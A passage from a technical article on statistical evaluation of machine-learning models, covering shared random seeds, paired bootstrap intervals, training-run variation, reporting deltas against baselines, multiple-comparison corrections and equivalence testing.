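Neither proof covers long answers. Once the models pick different tokens, they are continuing different texts, and their next-token probabilities can become less similar. If two models had a 99% chance of agreeing on each token, they would write the same 100-token answer only about 37% of the time. Two different answers can still both be right, so whether sharing seeds helps with long outputs has to be tested.

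### Results on three benchmarks

Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and three quantised versions of the largest (copies that store its numbers at lower precision). Each model answered every question with ten different seeds. For the college computer science questions from MMLU, they treated the difference over all 1,000 answers as the true value, then drew smaller subsets and measured how far each subset's difference was from that value.

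With shared noise, comparing the 1-billion and 3-billion models took 40% fewer samples to reach the same error of about 3.4 points. For the most similar models it took up to 75% fewer, which is equivalent to an interval half as wide from the same number of samples.

The team also tested all 28 pairs among eight Qwen models. The last column shows the share of pairs with a saving of at least 10%.

| Benchmark | Expected output | Llama models | Qwen pairs saving at least 10% |
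|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, college computer science | One letter | 40% fewer samples for 1B against 3B, up to 75% for similar models | About 40% |
| GSM8K, 1,319 school mathematics problems | One number | Savings for similar models only | About 61% |
| HumanEval | A short program | Savings for similar models only | About 32% |

The 75% figure is therefore a best case, and most Qwen pairs gained little on two of the three benchmarks. The team also prompted the models for short answers and turned off the newest Qwen model's reasoning mode. Models that reason for thousands of tokens before answering may well gain less.

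*Scoring What Matters* gives some evidence on longer outputs of up to 768 tokens. It compared a small Qwen model with three checkpoints from its later training, using 16 responses to each of 128 prompts. Sharing noise token by token reduced the standard error for fixed prompts to between 0.83 and 0.88 times its value without sharing, so the same precision would take 23% to 32% fewer samples.

A method that matches whole responses did better, with ratios of 0.72 to 0.77. It draws a response from the original model and reuses it for the checkpoint if it is at least as probable under the checkpoint as under the original model. Otherwise, it reuses the response with a probability equal to the checkpoint's probability for it divided by the original model's. If it doesn't reuse the response, it draws a replacement from those that are more probable under the checkpoint than under the original model.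 The method preserves each model's distribution, but it requires the probabilities of complete responses and sometimes many attempts to find a replacement.

When two models give the same response to a prompt, their scores differ by zero, so nobody needs to grade the response. The zero still belongs in the data, because dropping it would exaggerate the average difference and give the wrong standard error.

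The results for quantised models and neighbouring checkpoints suggest that fixing the random seed can help even when two models are not identical, but the benefit disappears as they become less alike. Wang calls the method brittle and says that it works only on the exact same model, which seems too strong given these results.

### Win rates depend on how outputs are matched

Sharing noise does not change the expected difference between two models' average scores, because each average depends on only one model's outputs. But it can change the expected win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's output to the other's, because that share depends on which outputs the judge compares with each other.

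Suppose a prompt has one good answer and one bad one, and two models give the good answer 40% and 50% of the time. With separate noise, the weaker model wins 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of comparisons, the stronger wins 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%, and the other 50% are ties. With shared Gumbel noise, the weaker model never wins, the stronger wins 10%, and 90% are ties. Either way, the stronger model's win rate is 10 points higher.

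With three models, sharing random seeds can change the ranking by average win rate, which is the mean of a model's win rates against the other two. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with two equally common prompts.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the good answer, prompt 1 | 40% | 48% | 50% |
| Chance of the good answer, prompt 2 | 100% | 90% | 89% |
| Average accuracy | 70.0% | 69.0% | 69.5% |
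| Average win rate, separate noise | 15.45% | 15.68% | 16.23% |
| Average win rate, shared noise | 5.25% | 2.25% | 3.00% |

Model 1 ranks last with separate noise and first with shared noise, and more data would not make the rankings agree. They differ because this win rate counts a tie the same as a loss. With separate noise, Model 1 wins slightly less often than the others, but it also loses less often, 14.7% of the time. If a tie counts as half a win, both ways of sampling give the same ranking, which is by average accuracy. With more than two levels of quality, the rankings can still differ even after this adjustment.

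The effect also appeared with real outputs. GPT-4o judged answers to 500 questions from a chatbot website, with ten seeds per question. With separate noise, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and its 8-bit version shared first place, at 38.6% and 38.3%. With shared noise, the figures were 36.7% and 35.6%, and the original model ranked first alone. Ties between the two were 24% more common with shared noise than with separate noise.

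Corvelo Benz and colleagues describe the shared-noise rankings as perhaps more intuitive, but their results are less clear in the Qwen and Mistral families, where sharing noise moved an original model below one or more of its quantised versions. The published margins of about ±0.2 points for the Llama models are too small to include the uncertainty from sampling new questions. Margins that small would require the average win rate to have a standard deviation of only 2.3 points across questions.

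Neither win rate is more correct in general. People who compare two chatbots normally see answers generated separately, so separate noise better matches a claim about how often users would prefer one model. Shared noise suits a comparison of average scores, where it affects only precision.

### Diffusion and flow models

Flow-matching models, like diffusion models, gradually turn random noise into an output. Two such models can produce similar outputs from the same noise, even if they were trained separately. *The FID Lottery* (Dufour, Efros and Pérez, 2026) cites earlier work by Zhang and others that found nearly the same mapping from noise to images in independently trained diffusion networks.

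The training objective explains why. At each noise level, the network learns to predict the average of the clean images that could have produced a given noisy one. That average depends on the training data and on how the noise was added, not on the network's initial weights. Two well-trained networks therefore make similar predictions, so a sampler that adds no further randomness follows similar paths with either network when it starts from the same noise.

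In a simplified example where each output is a single number instead of an image, one network turns noise z, with variance 1, into 0.5 + 1.2z and another turns it into 0.6 + 1.1z. If both networks use the same z, the difference between their outputs has a standard deviation of 0.1. If they use independent noise, the standard deviation is √(1.2² + 1.1²), or about 1.63.

This argument does not apply to generative adversarial networks, whose training does not fix which noise should produce which image. It is also weaker for diffusion models that differ in their training data or in how they add noise. If the sampler adds fresh noise at every step, the models must share all of it.

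When two models generate unconditionally from the same starting noise, the rows of their result files can be paired by that noise. The bootstrap can then resample the same row numbers from both sets of images, even for a metric computed on the whole set, such as FID. This narrows the interval only to the extent that the two models' FIDs rise and fall together across sets of starting noise.

### Matched episodes in robotics

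In *Task Convergent Flow Matching for Generative Robotics*, Paiola, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) improve the movements that a flow-matching model proposes by testing variations in a simulator. In each simulated episode, every version of their method gets the same starting state, random seeds and draw of source noise. The bootstrap draws a list of episode numbers 4,000 times and applies each list to both versions being compared. Over 400 episodes, the best version raised the success rate from 31.3% to 88.5% on PushT, a task of pushing a T-shaped block onto a target.

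Two of the smaller differences show that matching does not always produce a correlation. On a task of fitting two nuts onto pegs, one version succeeded in 17 more of the 400 episodes than another (88.8% against 84.5%). An unpaired interval for this difference would run from about −0.5 to 9.0 points. The paired interval excluded zero, which implies a correlation of at least about 0.2.

In a separate comparison of search methods on 200 PushT episodes, two methods succeeded 86.5% and 79.0% of the time. The unpaired formula gives an interval of about 0.1 to 14.9 points for the difference, but the paired interval contained zero. The two methods' successes must therefore have been almost uncorrelated, despite the shared starts and seeds. This is probably because a small change in how the robot touches the block can lead to a very different episode.

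All these intervals cover new starting conditions for one trained model, and retraining it could give different results.

### Checking that a shared seed worked

Setting the same seed in two programs does not guarantee that the models use the same noise in the same places. Several things can break the match:

- **Vocabulary.** Software assigns noise to token numbers, and token 500 may be a different word for each model. Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared only models from the same family. Where one version had extra control tokens, they used the larger vocabulary for both and gave the missing tokens a probability of zero.
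- **Sampler.** Two programs can turn the same random numbers into tokens by different rules, or sort the tokens before choosing.
- **Batch order.** If a program takes random numbers from one continuous stream, a prompt's noise depends on its place in the batch and on how long the other answers are.

To avoid the batch problem, a program can compute the noise from only the prompt's identifier, the sample number and the step. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* uses this approach. For agents whose sequences of actions diverge, *Luck Is Not Skill* describes a related method that ties each random draw to an event instead of a position in the stream.

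A basic test is to run one model twice with the same seed. If the outputs differ, the seed does not control all the randomness. The evaluator should then run both models with at least two seeds per target and estimate the covariance within targets. For target i, with scores $a_{ik}$ and $b_{ik}$ from seed k, it is

$$c_i=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_{ik}-\bar a_i)(b_{ik}-\bar b_i)$$

The average of $c_i$ over targets estimates c, and a bootstrap over targets gives an interval for it. If the average is close to zero, the shared seed has made no difference. The ordinary correlation between the two columns of scores is not a suitable check, because targets that are hard or easy in both columns can make it high even without shared noise.

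### Resampling when targets and seeds are shared

If each target has its own seeds, the cluster bootstrap needs no change, because the differences between the models already reflect the shared noise.

Sharing seeds does change how to compute an interval for a fixed set of targets. The within-target bootstrap must draw one list of sample numbers and use it for both models. The corresponding formula replaces $s_{A,i}^2+s_{B,i}^2$ with the sample variance of the differences $a_{ik}-b_{ik}$.

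Reusing the same few seeds for every target can make the bootstrap interval too narrow. If seeds 1 to 4 supply the starting noise for all 200 prompts of an image generator, a lucky seed may improve many images at once. The prompts' results are then no longer independent, and a bootstrap over prompts alone understates the uncertainty. The bootstrap would have to resample prompts and seeds separately and use every combination of the two, but four seeds are too few for this to work well. It is better to give every prompt fresh seeds and share them only between models.

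### Variation between training runs

A claim about a training recipe also has to account for variation between training runs. Dufour and colleagues measured this variation by training SiT-B/2, a flow-matching image generator, 25 times with different seeds. They generated images from each network with ten sampling seeds and calculated the FID of each set.

The average FID was 34.74. The standard deviation was 0.137 between sets of images from the same network, and 0.438, or 3.2 times as large, between the average FIDs of different networks. Although the recipe was always the same, the 250 results ranged from 33.59 (best) to 35.69 (worst).

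To find the source of the variation, they changed one kind of randomness at a time:

| What varied between training runs | Standard deviation of FID between runs |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.438 |
| Noise added during training | 0.336 |
| Initial weights | 0.294 |
| Order of the training data | 0.221 |
| Only rounding differences in the hardware | 0.047 |

Bootstrapping over samples or targets does not capture variation between training runs. Suppose a paper trains each of two recipes once and reports one FID for each. Sampling variation alone gives the difference a standard error of √2 × 0.137, or 0.19. Including training variation raises it to √2 × √(0.438² + 0.137²), or 0.65. A difference of 0.6 would be about three standard errors by the first figure and less than one by the second. Using more images would reduce only the sampling term, 0.137.

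Dufour and colleagues advise treating an FID gap below about 2% as inconclusive. That threshold is too low for comparing two recipes with one run each, because both runs vary. With the standard error of 0.65, the gap would have to reach 1.27, or 3.7% of the average FID, for its 95% interval to exclude zero.

Training longer or using a larger model did not remove the variation between runs. Across four model sizes and many checkpoints, the standard deviation between runs stayed between 0.74% and 2.06% of the average FID. Tuning each network's guidance, which controls how strongly the images follow their class label, reduced the standard deviation from 1.26% to 0.67% but changed which runs ranked best. These figures come from one family of models on one dataset, so other kinds of model may vary more or less.

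### Resampling training runs

For a claim about new runs, the bootstrap has to draw whole runs. If the metric is an average over targets and the claim also covers new targets, it draws targets as well:

```
repeat B times:
    runs_m  = R_m random runs of the method, with replacement
    runs_b  = R_b random runs of the baseline, with replacement
    targets = N random targets, one list for every run
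    delta   = mean(method[runs_m, targets]) - mean(baseline[runs_b, targets])
    save delta
interval = 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the saved deltas
```

Resampling both runs and targets is appropriate here, although resampling both targets and the samples within them is not. All the runs are evaluated on the same targets, so resampling only the runs would miss the data noise. For FID without prompts, the program omits the targets and averages each run's FID over its sampling seeds.

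Multiple outputs from one training run still count as one run. *OSCC* (2026), a study of noise in training agents for games with hidden information, has 5,120 groups of results for each of five training seeds. It reports each seed separately instead of treating the 25,600 groups as independent training runs, and recommends stating both the training unit and the evaluation unit.

With only a few runs, it is safer to calculate the two parts of the standard error separately and add their squares. In the forecasting comparison by Nagpal and colleagues, the standard error over tasks was about 1.8%, and the standard deviation between three training runs was about 1.9%. If both recipes had three runs and varied equally between runs, the training part would be 1.9% × √(2/3), or 1.6%. The combined standard error would be √(1.8² + 1.6²), or 2.4%.

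### Pairing runs by training seed

Two recipes can also share training seeds. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) trains both recipes with each seed, which fixes the initial weights, the order of the data and any random changes to the training examples. For each seed, it subtracts one recipe's score on a fixed test set from the other's. It then applies a BCa bootstrap to these differences, so each resample uses the same seeds for both recipes.

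*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) recommends the same design but overstates the benefit. It gives the standard deviation of an unpaired difference as $\sigma_A+\sigma_B$, when the correct value is $\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}$. If the two recipes are equally variable, the paper's value is 41% too large.

As with prompts, pairing by seed helps only if the two recipes' results are positively correlated. According to *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025), it works best when the seed controls most of the randomness and controls the same things in both recipes. If the architectures differ, for instance, the two networks start from different sets of weights even with the same seed.

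The SiT-B/2 results give a rough idea of the possible gain. When only the training noise varied, with the initial weights and data order fixed, the standard deviation was 0.336. Two runs that shared initial weights and data order but not noise would therefore have a correlation of about 1 − (0.336/0.438)², or 0.41, and pairing them would narrow the interval by 23%. This assumes both runs use the same recipe, and runs of different recipes would probably have a lower correlation.

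An evaluator cannot tell from a handful of runs whether pairing has worked. With five seeds and an observed correlation of 0.5, a 95% interval for the true correlation runs from about −0.7 to 0.96. The evaluator should therefore choose a paired or unpaired analysis before seeing the results, based on whether the recipes really share their randomness.

### What three to five runs can support

The bootstrap works poorly with so few runs, as it does with few targets. Percentile and BCa intervals cannot extend beyond the lowest and highest observed differences. If the differences are symmetric around the true value, three of them will all fall on the same side of it 25% of the time. Coverage therefore cannot exceed 75% with three paired runs or 94% with five, and with five it is lower in practice. When two recipes are equally good, one or the other will score higher on all three seeds a quarter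 of the time, and the interval will wrongly exclude zero.

The t interval accounts for the small number of runs if the scores are roughly bell-shaped, as FID scores were in Dufour and colleagues' main experiments. This table shows the typical half-width of the unpaired interval for the difference between two recipes whose scores vary as much as SiT-B/2's, with ten sampling seeds per run.

| Runs per recipe | Half-width of the 95% t interval, in FID | As a share of the average FID |
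|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.99 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 0.64 | 1.8% |
| 10 | 0.41 | 1.2% |
| 25 | 0.25 | 0.7% |

Three runs per recipe are enough to confirm a 10% improvement in FID, and five might confirm 3%. Confirming a 1% improvement would take more than ten runs. Dufour and colleagues suggest a lower threshold of two standard deviations divided by √N for N runs, but this describes the uncertainty in one recipe's average. The threshold for a difference between two recipes should be √2 times as large.

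The number of runs also matters when a paper reports only the best one. The best of five runs beats the average by about 1.16 standard deviations, which is 0.5 FID for SiT-B/2. For the largest model that Dufour and colleagues tested, the luckiest run needed half as much training as the unluckiest to reach the same FID. A paper that compared the best of several runs of its method with a single run of the baseline could therefore report a clear improvement even if the two recipes were identical.

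## Reporting deltas against a baseline

Many papers print an error bar on each model's score and leave readers to compare the bars. In the 200-prompt example, the method's 95% interval is 53.2% to 66.8% and the baseline's is 46.1% to 59.9%. These intervals overlap by 6.7 points, but the paired interval for the delta, 0.4 to 13.6 points, excludes zero.

### Overlapping intervals

If both scores have a standard error of s, their 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the scores are more than 1.96s + 1.96s = 3.92s apart. An unpaired interval for the delta excludes zero when the delta exceeds 1.96 × √2 × s, or 2.77s. With a correlation of 0.54 between the scores, a paired interval excludes zero when the delta exceeds 1.96 × √(2 × (1 − 0.54)) × s, or 1.88s. The table applies these criteria to the running example, where s is 3.5 points. The last column gives the chance of detecting a true difference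 of 7 points with 200 shared prompts.

| Criterion | Gap needed, in standard errors | Gap needed, in points | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals do not overlap | 3.92 | 13.7 | 2% |
| Unpaired interval excludes zero | 2.77 | 9.7 | 21% |
| Paired interval excludes zero | 1.88 | 6.6 | 55% |

Intervals that don't overlap are good evidence of a difference. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025), which ranks language models on MATH500, explains that this is because the unpaired standard error of the difference, √(s₁² + s₂²), is never larger than s₁ + s₂. The same is true of the paired standard error, which reaches s₁ + s₂ only at a correlation of −1.

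It is a mistake to treat overlapping intervals as evidence of no difference. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) safely concludes from separated intervals that the top models beat the middling ones. But requiring separated intervals would leave another pair in its table undecided. On the medical part of the evaluation, the interval for Gemma 3 4B is 48.4% to 54.4%, and the interval for Gemma 3 12B is 54.4% to 60.4%. These intervals touch, yet even an unpaired interval for the 6-point gap runs from about 1.8 to 10.2 points, which excludes zero. *XREPOTEST* (2026), a benchmark for writing software tests, treats a leading model as distinguishable from the runner-up if their intervals do not overlap, although both attempt the same tasks. It also compares pairs of models with McNemar's test, a paired test that is much more sensitive.

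An interval on the delta also shows how large the difference might be. Bestgen (2022), in *Please, Don't Forget the Difference and the Confidence Interval*, compared five systems that detect sentiment in laptop reviews. One system beat another by almost 5 points, with an interval of 1.3 to 8 points. The interval shows that the difference, though significant, could be substantial or negligible, which a significance test alone would not show. In another comparison, Bestgen repeated the analysis with 20 random splits of the data. The difference was significant in seven splits, but it never exceeded 0.018 on a correlation scale in any of the 20.

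### A model row and sentence

Miller suggests a table with the delta, its standard error, its interval and the correlation between the two models' scores. The evalci library prints a one-line claim with the delta, interval, P value and number of items. Neither format names the resampling unit or what stayed fixed. A fuller row for the running example would be:

| Method | Baseline | Delta | 95% interval | Targets × samples | Bootstrap | Correlation | Held fixed |
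|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60.0% | 53.0% | +7.0 points | 0.5 to 13.5 | 200 × 1 | Paired, over prompts | 0.54 | Trained models, grader |

In a sentence:

> On 200 prompts, with one answer per model per prompt, the method scored 60.0% and the baseline 53.0%, a difference of 7.0 points (95% interval 0.5 to 13.5). The interval comes from a paired percentile bootstrap over prompts with 10,000 resamples, and the correlation between the two models' per-prompt scores was 0.54. It accounts for variation from drawing new prompts of the same kind and new answers from these two models, but not from retraining the models or using a different grader.

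Reporting the correlation between the two models' scores lets readers check the standard error of the delta. In Miller's invented HumanEval example, the models have standard errors of 3.2 and 3.0 points and a correlation of 0.64, which imply a standard error of 2.6 points for the delta, but the table lists 2.1. For right-or-wrong scores, the four counts (90 both right, 30 only the method right, 16 only the baseline right, 64 neither right) are even more useful, because readers can recompute the interval, the correlation and McNemar's test from them.

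*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), a study of whether language models can predict the results of training runs, follows most of this advice. It reports paired differences in skill, the number of questions that both forecasters gave valid answers to, and the resampling unit for each type of question. It also notes that the intervals are not adjusted for the number of comparisons.

The best supplement to any row is a file of per-target scores. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audited 16 sources that claimed a compressed model was equivalent to the original. None had released per-item results for the tasks behind that claim, although three had released them for other tasks. Without per-item results, outsiders can't run the paired comparison, however many items the evaluation had. The file is only a few megabytes for a benchmark of a few thousand items.

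### Absolute and relative deltas

An increase in accuracy from 53% to 60% is a gain of 7 percentage points. It also means 13% more right answers (7/53) and 15% fewer wrong ones (7/47). Readers have to guess which of these an author means by "a 13% improvement".

How a delta is expressed can reverse a comparison. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom, 2026) trained models on Arabic and tested their reading comprehension in other languages. GPT-OSS-20B rose from 27% to 50% in Amharic and from 66% to 91% in Hebrew, similar gains of 23 and 25 points. The number of right answers grew by 85% in Amharic and 38% in Hebrew, while the number of wrong answers fell by 32% and 74%. Points are the safer choice for accuracy because random guessing on these four-option questions would score 25%, which makes the Amharic baseline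 of 27% a poor denominator.

Each bootstrap round for a relative delta draws one list of targets, computes both means on it, divides the method's mean by the baseline's, and subtracts 1. In the running example, the interval is about 1% to 27%. Dividing the ends of the absolute interval by the baseline's score of 53% gives 1% to 25% instead, because this treats the baseline's score as exact.

The shortcut is worse when the baseline's score is low. For right-or-wrong scores, the logarithm of the ratio has a standard error of about

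$$\sqrt{\frac{u_m+u_b}{R_m R_b}}$$

where $R_m$ and $R_b$ are the numbers of prompts that the method and the baseline get right, and $u_m$ and $u_b$ are the numbers that only one of them gets right. Suppose the method solves 20 of 200 prompts and the baseline solves 10, with 8 in common. The relative gain is 100%, and its interval is 19% to 236%. The shortcut gives 28% to 172%.

When tasks have errors on very different scales, a ratio of mean errors can give most of the weight to one task. Suppose a baseline has errors of 100 and 1 on two forecasting tasks, and a method has errors of 90 and 2. The ratio of the means is 92/101, a reduction of 9%, even though the method's error is 10% lower on one task and twice as high on the other. The geometric mean of the per-task ratios, 0.9 and 2, gives both tasks equal weight and is about 1.34, an increase of 34%.

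Nagpal and colleagues use the mean log ratio in their June 2026 study of forecasting models. With errors $m_i^{(a)}$ and $m_i^{(b)}$ on task i, they compute

$$d_i=\log m_i^{(a)}-\log m_i^{(b)},\qquad \text{relative delta}=\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i\Big)-1$$

The bootstrap resamples the column of $d_i$ values and converts each resampled mean to a percentage. This requires every score to be positive, so it does not work for right-or-wrong scores. The direction of the comparison also matters, because an error 17.5% below the baseline's means that the baseline's error is 21% above the method's.

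### Rewriting a vague claim

Nagpal and colleagues write that adding synthetic data to real training data "gives a clear gain" for the model Moirai-Small. Their tables support a more precise version. It uses CRPS, an error measure for forecasts that give a range of probable outcomes:

> On 97 forecasting tasks, Moirai-Small had an average CRPS of 0.685 after training on 75% real and 25% synthetic data, compared with 0.830 after training on real data alone. The relative difference was −17.5% (95% interval −20.0% to −15.0%, paired percentile bootstrap over 291 task–seed results, 10,000 resamples). The training data stayed fixed, and the interval does not fully cover variation between training runs.

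The 291 results come from 97 tasks, each evaluated with three training seeds. The bootstrap draws them separately, as if all 291 came from different tasks. If the three differences for a task have correlation r, the standard error is too small by a factor of √(1 + 2r). The bootstrap should have resampled whole tasks, keeping the results from all three seeds together.

The conclusion holds here. Even if the three differences for each task were identical, the interval would widen only to about −21.7% to −13.1%. For each training set, the standard deviation of CRPS across the three runs was about 2% of the mean, and including that variation as well would give an interval of roughly −22% to −12%.

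The smaller gains are less certain. For Chronos-T5-Mini, another forecasting model, an equal mixture of real and synthetic data reduced MASE, a measure of error in single-value forecasts, by 3.1% compared with real data. The published interval, −5.3% to −0.8%, would include zero if r were above about 0.4, which seems quite possible for models tested on the same task.

### Baseline scores copied from other papers

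A baseline score taken from another paper has its own sampling error, which the interval for the delta should include. In the running example, if the published score of 53% came from a different set of 200 prompts, the correct interval is −2.7 to 16.7 points. Subtracting exactly 53% from every resampled mean of the method ignores the baseline's error and gives a narrower interval of 0.2 to 13.8 points, which has a coverage of only 83%.

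If the baseline's score came from the same 200 prompts, the interval of 0.2 to 13.8 is close to the paired one, because at a correlation near 0.5 the effects of omitting the baseline's variance and the covariance almost cancel. Wang's rule of thumb relies on this coincidence. An author who has only the baseline's published mean can't check the correlation. With 120 and 106 right answers, the paired standard error could be anywhere from 1.8 to 6.6 points, depending on how much the two sets of solved prompts overlap.

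Without per-target scores, an unpaired interval is the practical choice, and it is conservative if the two models tend to succeed on the same prompts. For right-or-wrong scores, the evaluator can rebuild the baseline's column of scores from its published mean, as Chandrahas did for MMLU. Here the column would contain 106 ones and 94 zeros in any order, and the unpaired bootstrap would resample it separately from the method's column. For other metrics, the evaluator needs the baseline's published standard error and can combine it with the method's using the formula for independent scores.

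No interval accounts for differences in procedure, and the other paper may have used different instructions, a different scoring program or more attempts per prompt. Chandrahas notes that the MMLU table does not show whether all its scores came from one testing program or some came from the developers' own reports. Rerunning the baseline under the same procedure removes these differences and lets the evaluator pair the results. If that costs too much, the next best option is to score the baseline's saved outputs with the same program and pair those results. For this reason, Bestgen recommends that every paper using a public dataset release its predictions.

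### Several methods against one baseline

With several methods, each bootstrap round should apply one list of targets to all of them:

```
repeat B times:
    rows = n random row numbers from 1..n, with replacement
    base = metric(baseline[rows])
    for each method m:
        save metric(m[rows]) - base
```

The resulting deltas are not independent, because each subtracts the same baseline score. If the baseline had an unlucky run, every method looks better at once. Let A and C be two methods' scores and B the baseline's. Then

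$$\operatorname{Cov}(A-B,\;C-B)=\operatorname{Cov}(A,C)-\operatorname{Cov}(A,B)-\operatorname{Cov}(C,B)+\operatorname{Var}(B)$$

If two models are compared with the same baseline, all three scores have the same variance, and every pair of scores has the same correlation, then the two deltas have a correlation of 0.5. Five positive deltas against one baseline are therefore much weaker evidence than five independent successes.

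Kaplan measured this effect in the study of techniques that make language models cheaper to run. The scores of different techniques on the same prompt had a correlation of 0.49 in a pilot with one baseline answer per prompt, and 0.12 in the main study, which averaged two. Halving the baseline's noise variance would normally reduce a correlation of 0.5 only to about 0.33, so other differences between the two studies probably contributed. Extra baseline samples are still worthwhile because they reduce the noise in every delta in the table.

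A comparison between two methods needs its own interval. Suppose a variant of the method scores 56% on the 200 prompts. Its delta against the baseline is 3 points, with an interval of about −3.6 to 9.6 if its correlation with the baseline is also 0.54. The method's interval excludes zero and the variant's does not, but this does not show that the method is better than the variant. With the same two deltas against the baseline, the interval for the 4-point difference between the method and the variant is −2.6 to 10.6 if their scores also have a correlation of 0.54, and 0.9 to 7.1 if they disagree on only ten prompts, nine of which the method gets right.

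### Adjusting for the number of comparisons

The more methods an evaluator tests, the more likely at least one interval will exclude zero by chance. If five methods are all exactly as good as the baseline and their deltas have a correlation of 0.5, this happens about 18% of the time.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. Without a correction, at least one of the six pairs differed significantly in 19% of 2,000 simulations. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, lowered this to 4%. The paper also compared six real models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three afterwards.

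Holm's procedure controls the family-wise error rate at the same level as Bonferroni's but can detect more differences. It sorts the P values and compares the smallest with 0.05/M, where M is the number of comparisons, the next with 0.05/(M − 1), and so on, stopping at the first failure. Suppose five methods have P values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.40. The first two pass because 0.004 is below 0.01 and 0.011 is below 0.0125. The third fails because 0.020 is above 0.0167, so the procedure stops and the last two fail as well. Bonferroni's procedure compares every P value with 0.01, so only the first method would pass.

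Holm's procedure gives decisions but no convenient intervals. Simultaneous intervals are wider, so that all of them contain their true deltas in 95% of repeated evaluations. The shared resamples make them easy to compute:

1. In each round, take every method's resampled delta, subtract its observed delta, ignore the sign and divide by its standard error.
2. Save the largest of these values.
3. Take the 95th percentile of the saved values as the multiplier c.
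4. Report each delta plus or minus c standard errors.

For five methods whose deltas have a correlation of 0.5, c is about 2.51 instead of 1.96. Bonferroni would use 2.58 because it does not account for the correlation. If the method in the running example were one of five candidates, its simultaneous interval would be −1.4 to 15.4 points, which includes zero.

Bestgen sees no reason to adjust confidence intervals for multiple comparisons, because they describe the uncertainty in an estimate and are not tests. This is reasonable if readers consider each delta separately. It is less convincing when a table highlights the intervals that exclude zero. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling*, for instance, marks the methods whose unadjusted interval against the baseline excludes zero. These marks work as tests, so the number of comparisons matters.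 That number should include methods that the authors tried but left out of the paper.

Choosing the method with the largest delta also exaggerates that delta. If none of five methods is better than the baseline and each delta has a standard error of 3.4 points, the highest-scoring method will still beat the baseline by about 2.8 points on average. An evaluator can get an unbiased estimate by running the chosen method and the baseline again on new prompts.

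### Error bars on leaderboards

A leaderboard usually shows one error bar per model, but the uncertainty in a difference depends on which two models are compared. Wang describes a baseline and two models that are similar to each other but very different from the baseline. The difference between the two similar models is much less noisy than the difference between either one and the baseline.

With four models, it may be impossible to find error bars that combine to the correct standard error for every pair. Suppose the models form two pairs of near twins, and the standard error of the difference is 1.6 points between twins and 3.4 points between any other two models. If each bar represents a standard error of 1.1 points, the bars are right for twins, since √(1.1² + 1.1²) is about 1.6, but they also imply 1.6 for every other pair, less than half the true value. Bars of 2.4 points are right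 for the other pairs but imply 3.4 for twins, more than twice the true value.

The problem is sometimes small. The ten pairwise intervals among Bestgen's five systems differed in width by at most 25%. But correlations between the neighbouring MMLU-Pro models that Kotawala examined ranged from 0.45 to 0.99. If the models' scores have equal variances, the paired standard error at the lowest correlation is about seven times the one at the highest.

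Some leaderboards combine all of a model's comparisons into one number instead of showing each pair. Chatbot Arena uses a rating like those of chess players, and CRUXEval compares every model with one reference model. Wang points out that both approaches lose information specific to each pair, and recommends that leaderboards calculate the noise for every pair instead. A website could let readers choose two models and show the paired delta. A printed table could save space by listing intervals only for models next to each other in the ranking, but those intervals don't apply to other pairs.

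### No difference shown or shown to be equivalent

Two models can differ in quality even when the interval for their difference includes zero. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) reports acceptance rates of 9.5%, 9.5% and 21.4% for three AI agents. In a paired test on the 70 prompts with grades for all three, no two agents differed significantly. The paper rightly treats its ranking as unsupported by the test, but there are too few prompts to tell whether the agents are equal or the 12-point gap reflects a real difference.

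To show equivalence, an evaluator must decide before seeing the results how large a difference would matter. Kaplan chose a margin of 0.3 points on a 7-point rating scale and called a technique equivalent to the original model if the 90% interval for its delta lay entirely between −0.3 and 0.3. This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a loss larger than the margin and one to rule out a gain larger than it. Each test uses one end of the interval, so a 90% interval is enough.

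The results show how the verdict differs from checking whether the interval contains zero. The published intervals are 95% intervals, which are slightly wider than those used for the verdicts.

| Comparison with the original model | Delta | 95% interval | Includes zero? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen at 4-bit precision, all 220 prompts | +0.01 | −0.10 to 0.12 | Yes | Equivalent |
| Qwen at 4-bit precision, 40 hard problems | +0.24 | −0.12 to 0.59 | Yes | Undetermined |
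| Llama with strict speculative decoding, all prompts | −0.14 | −0.27 to −0.01 | No | Equivalent |
| Qwen at 3-bit precision, all prompts | −0.70 | −0.85 to −0.55 | No | Worse |

The Llama result is significantly different from zero, but it is also equivalent because its whole interval lies within the margin. On the 40 hard problems, the difference is not significant, and the interval excludes a loss larger than 0.3 but not a gain larger than 0.3.

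Sometimes the only question is whether one method is worse than another. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) compares two ways of training language models to sort texts into categories. The intervals for the difference in F1 are −0.010 to 0.050 on one dataset and −0.003 to 0.047 on the other, and the paper cites their inclusion of zero as support for the phrase "matches or exceeds". The lower limits are better support, because they suggest that the first approach is at most 0.01 worse. That would be a sound claim if the margin had been chosen in advance. However, the intervals come from one training seed, and on the second dataset the first approach trained successfully with only one of four seeds. A claim about the training method would have to include those failures.

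Showing that two models are equivalent usually takes far more data than researchers expect after a test finds no difference. With 200 prompts like those in the running example, a 90% interval extends about 5.5 points on each side of the delta, so even an observed delta of zero could not show equivalence within 3 points. Showing that would take about 700 prompts even with an observed delta of zero, and about 2,200 to have an 80% chance of success when the models are equal.

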